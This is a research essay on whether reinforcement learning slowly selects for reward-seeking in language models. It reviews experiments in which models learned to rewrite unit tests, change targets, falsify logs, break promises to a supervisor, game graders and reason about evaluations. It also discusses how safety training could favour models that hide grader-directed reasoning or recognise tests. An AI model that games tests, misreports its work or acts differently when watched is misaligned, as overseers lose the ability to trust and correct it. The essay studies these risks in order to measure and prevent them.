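*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar null results with a simpler task. The model receives a set of numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because it can edit both, it can earn full reward by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

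Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the problems. Cheating could have earned them much more reward, because a successful cheat passes every time while an honest attempt often fails, but they apparently tried it too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, training these six models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Around 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, happened to cheat. The models still cheated almost never when reinforcement learning began, but several started to exploit the test within 100 steps. One eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. Two others stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

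How a model cheated depended on what it had a chance of trying. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen the examples almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. Both models could use either method, and both methods earned the same reward.

### What separates the cases

The nominal size of a reward difference is a poor guide to its effect on training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a prediction bonus made agents collapse even though it could never exceed 1% of the reward for completing a task. Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help, because GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. But six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* didn't adopt a method that would have earned them full reward every time.

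How common the habit is at the start matters a great deal. Khalifa and Khan's team tested this separately by fine-tuning three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and then applying the same reinforcement learning. All the Llama-3.2-3B versions ended up cheating in about 80% of answers, and the share of cheating examples affected only how soon they got there, as the growth laws predict for a habit with a constant advantage. In the two Qwen models, the versions trained on 5% cheating examples levelled off at cheating in about 19% and 40% of answers, while the others reached 45–52%, so the starting tendency still affected the result at the end of the run.

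The strength of the link between a habit and reward also matters, and Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) varied it deliberately in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model so that its answers containing the word "AI" were better than its other answers, then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 usually ranked the one without "AI" higher. But after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to 100%.

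They also made versions of the model in which answers containing "AI" were only slightly better than other answers, or about equally good. Without training these versions further, they sampled 16 answers at a time and kept the one with the highest score. The share of chosen answers containing "AI" rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were slightly better, and didn't rise when they were about equally good.

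The pressure should be called "weak" only with care, because the method of comparison magnified the difference. For each prompt, Hahm and colleagues paired the best of four answers with the worst. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 22.6% of these pairs, and only the worse answer did in 0.7%. Pairing answers this way turned a slight advantage in quality into an almost one-sided preference before the reward model was trained. Choosing the best of 16 answers is also a single round of selection, so it shows which way the reward pushes but not whether repeated small updates add up.

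The habit grew less in ordinary models where the word had no connection with quality. The experimenters trained two such models with the biased reward model, and the share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Those figures come from the point in each run where the answers were judged best, so the word might have become more common with further training.

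The reward model's preference for "AI" could also fade. In each round of another experiment, the team added comparisons between answers from its latest trained model, built a new reward model, and restarted reinforcement learning from the original model. Because nearly all the new answers contained "AI", the new comparisons did little to train the reward model to favour the word. By the fifth round, the habit grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the answers.

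On this evidence, the habits that grew were usually ones the model already produced fairly often, or could easily start producing, and the reward favoured them in most of the situations where they appeared. The habits that stayed rare were ones the model had seldom tried, or that needed a different trick for each grader. Model family also mattered, for reasons none of these measurements explains. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same cheating examples as the models that went on to cheat, but it did not go on to cheat itself.

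These comparisons provide little evidence about very weak pressure over very long runs. The reward gap behind Qwen3's thinking habit was about 0.045 by the rough estimate above, and the run lasted 268 updates. The reward gap behind the goblins is unknown. None of these experiments tracked a habit with a measured reward advantage of 0.01 or less through thousands of updates and compared it with a matching run in which the habit earned no extra reward.

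## Does reasoning about reward grow during training?

Reward-seeking is the motivation at the centre of the debate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of it, or something close to it, from their own training runs. These measurements show how common reasoning about graders became, but provide much less evidence of how much extra reward that reasoning earned.

### What o3 wrote as training went on

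Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a capabilities-only stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on alignment evaluations, which are invented situations that tempt a model to lie, cheat or underperform. The share of attempts in which the model identified the situation as an alignment evaluation in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this training included no alignment environments.

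The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, so the model hadn't started calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming more broadly, including reasoning about whether hidden tests will run, became more common on both kinds of evaluation.

A rise from 2% to 20.6% is about 2.5 in log-odds. With h = 1, a constant reward gap of 0.01 would produce that rise in about 250 updates under the replicator law, or about 5,000 under the plain-gradient law. A gap of 0.1 would take a tenth as many updates. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't give the number of updates or compare the rewards of rollouts with and without this reasoning, so the rise could have come from either weak or strong pressure. The rise also appeared on tests outside the training set, so whatever earned the reward had to transfer to those tests.

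Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention any topic, including its grader. But length can't fully explain the rise in metagaming, because in one test, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. In this test, the model has recorded values above a required limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies the log.

The growth also depended on incentives. In another test, the experimenters told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training, but there was no such increase when they said that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. This suggests that the reasoning was not just a verbal tic, which would probably have spread in both versions.

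A search for the word "grader" would have missed some of the growth. Late in training, the model increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it from outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only by reading many transcripts. The model also looked for a grader in its environment more often.

The model's behaviour changed less than its reasoning. In one test, the model answers a private survey that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse those powers if the answers look too power-seeking. Over training, the model considered more and more theories about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions started high, fluctuated, and ended about where it began.

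Successful reward hacking also stayed very low across all the training environments. If reasoning about the grader had grown because it helped the model cheat, successful cheating should have grown too, unless OpenAI's monitoring missed it. The reasoning may instead have helped the model earn reward without cheating, as in the coding example, or it may have grown as a side effect of some other habit.

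### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour because a model can act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down, and what it does write about the grader may not affect its actions. If a model acts to satisfy its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does.

The experimenters taught the model beliefs about what the grader prefers through further training on invented style guides, news articles, meeting transcripts and other documents that treat the beliefs as fact. The documents describe the grader's preference but avoid showing an AI acting on it, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate. The experimenters didn't simply state the preference in the prompt because capable models may treat such a statement as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript, where it wrote its code the way the user wanted.

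A single belief would be hard to interpret. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Then:

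grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both preferences, positive for one that follows the grader's preference and negative for one that follows the users'. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the shares to log-odds.

They repeated this for two other choices of style, and with the grader's opponent changed to OpenAI's leadership or to a fictional European Union law, which served as a control. In all, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, again from before safety training, and tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

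The average grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three opponents, with an estimated probability of growth of 1.000 in each case. The average gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, although the probability of some growth was still 0.98 for users against EU law.

The results vary more across individual evaluations. The probability of growth exceeds 0.95 in 27 of the 42 combinations of an evaluation and one of the grader's opponents, compared with 6 of 42 for pairings without the grader. On realistic programming exercises, the probabilities for the three grader pairings were only 0.60, 0.66 and 0.81. On coding tasks that include an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, since the probability that it grew was 0.17.

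These probabilities account for the limited number of test attempts but not for luck in the fine-tuning, which the researchers did once for each setting. As a check, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, and the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. That is reassuring, but fully independent repeats would probably vary more, because any two of the five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents.

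Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, which it needs to finish its task. One set of documents told the model that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

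| What the model learned about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the margin of error is at most 6 points. The difference in Log Falsification was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

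Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint to well below its original level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. In the late checkpoint, promise-breaking stayed near its original level when the grader rewarded finishing the task. Part of the change over training may be that general discussion of honesty lost its influence unless the grader also rewarded honesty.

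Simpler tests don't show the same growth. When the experimenters put cues about the grader directly into the prompt or the working files, the two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. These tests are less reliable because models can recognise them, but without their support, the evidence that *behaviour* became more reward-seeking comes mainly from experiments that taught the models beliefs.

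### Testing the method on models with known habits

To check the method on models whose motivations they had some reason to know, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its role least well.

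A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning until they cheated by editing the unit tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more explicitly, which fits the larger increase.

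The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than that one trick. This is hard to reconcile with Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments on the same two base models, where training produced a set of tricks but only a mild inclination to use them. A model might readily follow a grader's preference when doing so takes no effort, as with a choice of quotation marks, and still make little effort to find new ways to cheat.

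Redwood's models were under strong pressure, because editing a test can turn a failure into a pass. The results support using the grader gap as a measurement, but they don't show that weak pressure builds up.

### Evidence from other models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for reasoning about graders that the model never wrote down. The search covered tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded internal activity at fifty random points in each episode and used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to translate it into short descriptions. A classifier then judged whether the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader.

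In about 5% of episodes, they did so even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of episodes, a second classifier judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader, though that figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and it suspects 5% may be too low because it sampled only a small fraction of the text. The 5% is also an average over training, so it doesn't measure growth.

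Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, reports that awareness of graders increased during training. This awareness also differed between groups of coding environments and was lower in settings that resembled deployment.

In one coding transcript, the model found the reference solution in the project's history and copied a choice from it. In its written reasoning, the model defended the choice as reasonable engineering. A tool that translates the model's internal activity produced text about needing the reasoning to *look* like good engineering practice rather than like matching the grader. The tool's output can include made-up content, so Anthropic doesn't treat it as a reliable record of what the model was thinking.

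According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is the closest evidence here to a measurement of a reward gap, because it suggests that thinking about the grader increased the model's reward. But some of the drop could be due to general damage, which suppressing part of a model's internal activity can cause. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's awareness of being evaluated, the quality of its output fell measurably, and suppressing unrelated control directions lowered it too.

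*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's results concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking directly. A model can think about its grader and still do what the user asked.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has the broadest comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that developers and users didn't intend. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that an answer exists in the right format. The model games the specification if it invents a summary without mentioning the empty file.

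One study tested four pairs of open models, in which the later model was trained from the earlier one with reinforcement learning. The later model gamed the specification more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate other reasoning models' written reasoning.

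Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more with reasoning set to high than to low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. Longer reasoning alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the large difference between the models before and after training.

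Two data points for each pair are too few to distinguish steady growth from a sudden jump. The earlier models were also less capable, and some struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the frontier models' training data, so they couldn't tell how much gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

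### What else could have raised the curve?

Højmark and colleagues found that later o3 checkpoints brought up the documents more often while working on tasks. In ten of the evaluations, among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning, the rate rose from about 1% to 11%. Later checkpoints may simply understand their situation better, although all four checkpoints could answer direct questions about what the grader preferred.

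To correct for this, they repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled one of the taught preferences. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But the correction left very little early data, at most 1.1% of attempts on each of those ten evaluations. It may also have removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate, because a model that cares about its grader has more reason to recall facts about that grader.

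Another possibility is that grading and programming are closely related ideas, so a model that reasons more like a software engineer is also more likely to reason about its grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is even closer to programming, but they haven't run that test. The gap also grew in scenarios about sabotage and falsified reports, which makes this explanation less likely, although those scenarios still required the model to write code.

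A few environments with strong incentives could also produce the growth. A gap of one point in one task out of a hundred has the same average as a gap of 0.01 in every task. If the habit transfers fully between tasks, its average growth under the replicator law is also the same. Anthropic's finding that awareness of graders varies between groups of coding environments would fit strong incentives in a few environments. If that is the cause, a developer could remove most of the pressure by repairing those environments, which wouldn't work if the pressure were weak and present everywhere.

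A third possible explanation is that o3 was applying a habit of ordinary test-checking. On an impossible programming task, its written reasoning included the question of whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, as a careful programmer's might. If o3 learned this habit on coding tasks and carried it over to surveys and compliance reports, metagaming would increase without any reward for thinking about oversight as such, and successful cheating could stay rare, as it did. This explains o3's written reasoning better than it explains the honesty results, in which the late checkpoint kept or broke a promise depending on which it predicted the grader would favor.

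Developers could separate some of these explanations with data they may already have. At several points in a run, they could compare the average reward of rollouts with and without reasoning about the grader, on the same tasks. This would show whether the reward gap was small, whether it was shrinking and which environments it came from. A stronger test would be a matching run with shuffled rewards, like the single shuffled update that Zhu and colleagues used for Qwen3's thinking habit. Without such evidence, the rising curves show that reasoning about the grader grew, but not how strong the selection pressure was. The curves also come from few runs. The behavioural trend comes from one o3 run, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that written metagaming also increased in more recent runs.

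The curves also don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both models that seek the grader's approval as an end in itself and models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Both kinds would follow the grader in these tests, but they could behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

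### What safety training changed

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including on safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint of the capability run with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

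The improvement in Log Falsification is large, but the model may have learned either to report honestly for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. The grader gap might help distinguish the two, but Højmark and colleagues measured it only on o3 checkpoints without safety training.

Metagaming could plausibly survive safety training because, when a model guesses what the grader wants and answers wrongly, training can correct the answer by changing the guess. That may take a smaller change than giving the model a different reason to behave well. Training directly against the written reasoning could make the problem worse by teaching the model to hide its reasoning about the grader.

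Written metagaming is rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside OpenAI, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. Both rates cover only what the models wrote, and Anthropic's results on Opus 4.8 suggest that written reasoning can leave out much of a model's awareness of graders.

Safety work could renew the pressure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that when a developer catches a model misbehaving in deployment, the developer may turn the incident into a new evaluation and work to improve scores on it. A model that correctly guesses when someone is watching would misbehave only where nobody catches it, so its misbehaviour would never become an evaluation. Each round of corrections would then favour models that guess well.

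## Would much longer training reach the endpoint?

The endpoint is the behaviour that training would produce if it continued without limit. Published runs on language models are far shorter than the millions of updates people often imagine when they argue about the endpoint.

### How long are real runs?

DeepSeek's 10,400 updates are still among the higher published counts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 7,400 updates on a model with 8 billion parameters, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a run of 7,100 updates on a larger model. It puts ProRL, an NVIDIA project on prolonged training, at about 2,000 steps.

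*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on what appears to be the same run, mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but that doesn't fit the compute used. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or 500 hours, so 200,000 updates would leave nine seconds for each. The program made four updates from every round of 4,096 long answers, so the model would have had only 36 seconds to write and learn from them all. With 2,000 rounds, it would have had 15 minutes per round.

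Among newer reports, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes improvement over "many thousands of steps". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run of 20,000 updates, but with a very small model that solves mazes.

| Run | Updates | Rollouts per update | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 7,400 | 2,048 | 15 million |
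| Small maze-solving model | 20,000 | 4,096 | 82 million |

(The second row assumes that the batch size of 2,048 counts individual answers, as the paper's other batch sizes do.)

Game-playing agents have trained for much longer. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero made 3.1 million updates in 40 days, according to its 2017 paper. Those updates taught a network to match the results of a search and predict the winner, so they aren't equivalent to GRPO updates. But playing and scoring a game of Go takes very little compute, while a coding agent may need many minutes for one task. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a run on software engineering tasks averaged 22.4 minutes per step. At that pace, a million steps would take about 43 years.

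Therefore, no published language-model run has lasted "millions of updates." Companies rarely disclose update counts for their largest models, so some unpublished runs may be longer, but finishing a million updates in a year would require one every 32 seconds.

Long runs do involve millions of rollouts, but developers can add rollouts without adding updates. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used about 25,000 rollouts per step, so 212 of its steps would use as many rollouts as DeepSeek's whole run. Developers can also use extra compute for longer rollouts, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in the MiMo-V2.6 run. A tenfold increase in training compute may therefore involve no increase in updates.

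For the grader-checking habit, 15 million rollouts are enough for reward to reliably favour it if it starts in at least 0.01% of them. The number of updates needed depends on the growth law. With h = 1 and a constant gap of 0.01, a habit that starts at 0.1% needs 690 updates to reach half of rollouts under the replicator law and 101,000 under the plain-gradient law. Published runs use a number of updates between those two figures. If real training is closer to the replicator law, a habit like this has already had time to take over. If it is closer to the plain-gradient law, runs ten times longer could produce behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

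### What a flat reward curve can hide

Khatri and colleagues found that, after an early phase, the pass rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, M is the computing power needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted ceiling was 0.645, with M at about 10,900 GPU-hours and B at 1.7. By this formula, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well.

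The ceiling is below the best score that the reward allows. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In another, longer answers raised it from 0.61 to 0.645. The bandit theorems describe a learner that eventually always chooses the best action, but these runs levelled off at a point that depended on numerical precision and answer length.

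At the ceiling pass rate of 0.645, more than a third of attempts were still failing. If the grader-checking habit prevented one in twenty of those failures, its reward gap would be about 0.018, nearly twice the gap in the coding example. If the habit then spread from almost no rollouts to all of them, the pass rate would rise by the same 0.018, which is less than the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling. A habit could therefore spread to every rollout during the flat part of the curve without a noticeable change in the scores.

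The curve's shape also matters for predicting habits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar curve from the spread of a strategy that earns more reward than the alternatives. Its proof assumes that the average reward with and without the strategy stays constant, and approximates the strategy's log-odds by a straight line in the logarithm of computing power. Each doubling of the run then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whereas under the replicator law each update does.

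These two rules can give similar predictions for a long time before they diverge. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of rollouts after 1,000 updates and in 2.7% after 10,000. If its log-odds grow with the logarithm of the number of updates, it will reach 7% after 100,000. If they grow by the same amount with each update, it will reach 99.8%. A tester with only the first two measurements couldn't tell which result to expect.

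Even for reward, which developers measure constantly, the choice of curve can ruin a forecast. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Leaving out a little more of the early data lowered that prediction to 74%.

### How the loss of variety can fix a habit in place

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models with no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Cui and colleagues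 fitted the relationship with a simple formula:

score = b − a·e^H

where H is entropy and a and b are constants for each model. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the formula predicts a maximum score of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no variety left.

*What Broke & Why* describes the cause as a feedback loop in which a model that concentrates on its successes explores less, finds fewer new kinds of success and narrows further. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that a model in this state may settle too early on a solution that is only locally best.

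The outcome for a slow-growing habit could therefore depend on which pattern is more common when the answers stop varying. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it can select for a habit only if some of those answers show the habit and others don't. Suppose the coding model comes to ask about its grader in every answer to a tenth of its questions and in no answer to the rest. Its overall propensity is 10%, but no group contains both kinds of answer, so training couldn't act on the habit directly even if the reward gap were large. The habit could change only by chance or through transfer from other changes, and this would preserve a harmful habit as well as a harmless one.

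But low entropy doesn't prove that this has happened. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 and found nearly identical entropy at each step, although the larger batch led to much better scores on other tests. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Entropy is also an average over every token, and few tokens relate to a particular motivation. A model's wording could be almost fixed while its choice between two plans still varied. To find out whether selection on a habit has stopped, a tester would have to count the groups whose answers still differ in that habit.

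### Keeping a long run going

NVIDIA's team found that sampling answers more randomly only delayed the loss of variety. They had more success when they added a weak KL penalty, raised the upper clipping limit and removed questions that the model always or never solved. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model with the current one and reset the optimizer.

These methods generally make build-up more plausible. They let rare tokens become more likely, preserve differences in reward, and replace the reference model, which removes the limit that a KL penalty would place on a habit.

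The NVIDIA training consisted of eight successive runs. The team added instruction-following tasks in the third run. The model then began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team started to penalize that. Later they doubled the number of answers per question, then halved it for the last run and allowed longer answers. *Scaling Up RL* therefore shows that a model can keep improving for a long time, but not what a fixed set of incentives does over that time.

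Other projects also intervene when variety falls. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents on tasks with more than 75 rounds of tool use. It reports that progress can stop because entropy has collapsed, before the model has reached its full performance. Its training program monitors for this and restores exploration when it happens.

Such remedies can fail in a long run. Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates to the tokens most responsible for the loss of variety. According to verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library, they improved average scores over ordinary GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, longer training took a Clip-Cov model further from the best-rewarded behaviour. At step 3,600 it still solved 60.8% of the problems, but 400 steps later its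 accuracy was down to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and because nearly all of them failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from.

### Will more training close the remaining distance?

Because Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the endpoint, they recommend treating success under selection as "a crucial but not overriding factor" and giving weight to several possible motivations, instead of predicting whichever one training favours most. They also suggest how a motivation that earns slightly less reward could survive. A model that mostly wants to follow instructions could have a few minor habits that earn most of the reward it would otherwise miss, while following instructions remains its main motivation.

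The arguments of Kokotajlo, Højmark and colleagues, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that more training would leave less room for this. Carlsmith, who is less committed to either view, compares training with evolution. Evolution has left humans a lot of slack, since they could have many more descendants than they do. But he can imagine much longer selection producing creatures that pursue reproduction more actively.

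Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason why longer runs might favour reward-seeking over scheming. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to some later goal, so it needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating. The essay suggests that this reasoning may gradually disappear if training never uses it, leaving a model that wants reward or something close to it. It calls the emergence of such motivations "far from certain". If the unused reasoning is almost no disadvantage in training, the pressure to remove it is also very weak, so this argument too depends on weak pressure building up.

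Both sides expect more reinforcement learning to weaken starting tendencies, and both accept that real training stops short of the endpoint. They disagree about how close future training will get. Published reward curves don't settle this, because a model can stop improving while a third of its attempts still fail.

More computing power favours the second group only if it produces more selection on the same difference. A longer run on the same tasks does this if the difference persists and some variety remains. Broader training does it if the same motivation helps on each new task. Longer rollouts may not, because each one still earns a single reward, which has to cover more decisions. Anyone predicting the effect of "ten times more training" should therefore specify whether they mean a longer run, broader training or longer rollouts.

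### Developers change the incentives along the way

Developers usually stop or change a run before it reaches the endpoint its rewards favor. In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek used reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. The stage lasted 1,700 updates, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports using these preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because the model might exploit them if they were used for longer.

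Other developers watch for exploits and repair them. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that analyses rollouts for signs of reward hacking, which its developers use to improve the rewards and create new training tasks. A repair can quickly undo a lot of slow growth. Under the replicator law with h = 1, a gap of 0.01 adds 10 to a habit's log-odds over 1,000 updates, and a penalty of 0.1 removes that gain in 100. But the developer first has to notice the habit, and the penalty has to weaken the motivation behind it as well as its visible signs.

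A new grader can also create reward differences between answers that used to score the same. In *MiMo-V2.6*, an AI grader compares programs that have all passed the tests and favours the more accurate and efficient ones, so selection continues after the model has learned to pass. This could work against the grader-checking habit, because the extra reasoning uses tokens. But a model can influence an AI grader in ways that it can't influence a fixed test, so reasoning about what the grader rewards might become more useful.

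Testing before release is another form of selection. If developers discard or retrain models that fail their tests, a model that visibly seeks reward will be selected against even if it earned the most reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris hope that this selects for the motivations developers want, but warn that it could instead select for models that recognize the tests. *Fitness-Seekers* describes one way this could happen. If developers repeatedly train away visible reward-seeking, they may be left with a model that is motivated to keep its influence over future behaviour and will give up reward to avoid being caught. Selection would then work against reward-seeking instead of for it, but the resulting motivation could be harder to detect.

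### When a habit outlives the model

A new model can keep habits from an earlier one even when its training restarts from the original pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how R1 was trained. After earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek went back to the original pretrained model, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then applied reinforcement learning again. The restart discarded the earlier changes to the weights, but DeepSeek had used the earlier model to generate reasoning examples, which could carry over its habits. OpenAI's goblins may have persisted from one model to the next in a similar way.

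Choosing only correct answers as examples adds little selection of its own. If rollouts with the grader-checking habit pass 81% of the time and others pass 80%, filtering multiplies the habit's odds by 81/80. A habit in 5% of rollouts would rise to 5.06%, and the same filter would have to be repeated for about 237 generations of models to bring it to 50%. Imitating the examples matters mainly because it preserves what reinforcement learning has already built up.

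The relevant length may therefore be the total training across a series of models. Ten successive runs of DeepSeek's length would provide 104,000 updates, enough for the habit that starts at 0.1% to reach half of rollouts even under the plain-gradient law. This assumes that each model passes on the habit in full and that the gap stays at 0.01, which is unlikely given how often developers change their tasks and graders. But no single run would look long enough for the habit to take over, and the habit would stay below 1% for most of the series.

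Developers can weaken the connection. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text from language models in pretraining, tried to filter AI-generated material out of its data, and began reinforcement learning without showing the model any earlier reasoning traces. But habits can still spread within one project. Microsoft AI trained one specialist model for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities into a single model.

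### Experiments that could settle it

To forecast a habit's growth, researchers need to measure its reward gap at several points in a run. For a common habit, a developer's existing records may be enough. If a habit appears in 5% of rollouts in a run of DeepSeek's size, each tenth of the run contains about 27,000 examples of it. The average reward of those examples would have a standard error of about 0.0025, small enough to detect a gap of 0.01. A habit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts would have about 530 examples and a standard error of 0.017, too large to detect that gap.

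For rare habits, experimenters could insert the thought into the model's reasoning. They would take a saved checkpoint, add "what will the grader check?" to a random half of the attempts at each problem, and compare the rewards. With 40,000 attempts of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.003. Those 80,000 rollouts are only slightly more than MiMo-V2.6 uses in three training steps. Random insertion would also test whether the thought *causes* higher reward, which experimenters can't determine from ordinary records. An inserted thought may not work like one the model produced itself, so it would help to compare the results of insertion with those from ordinary records on a common habit.

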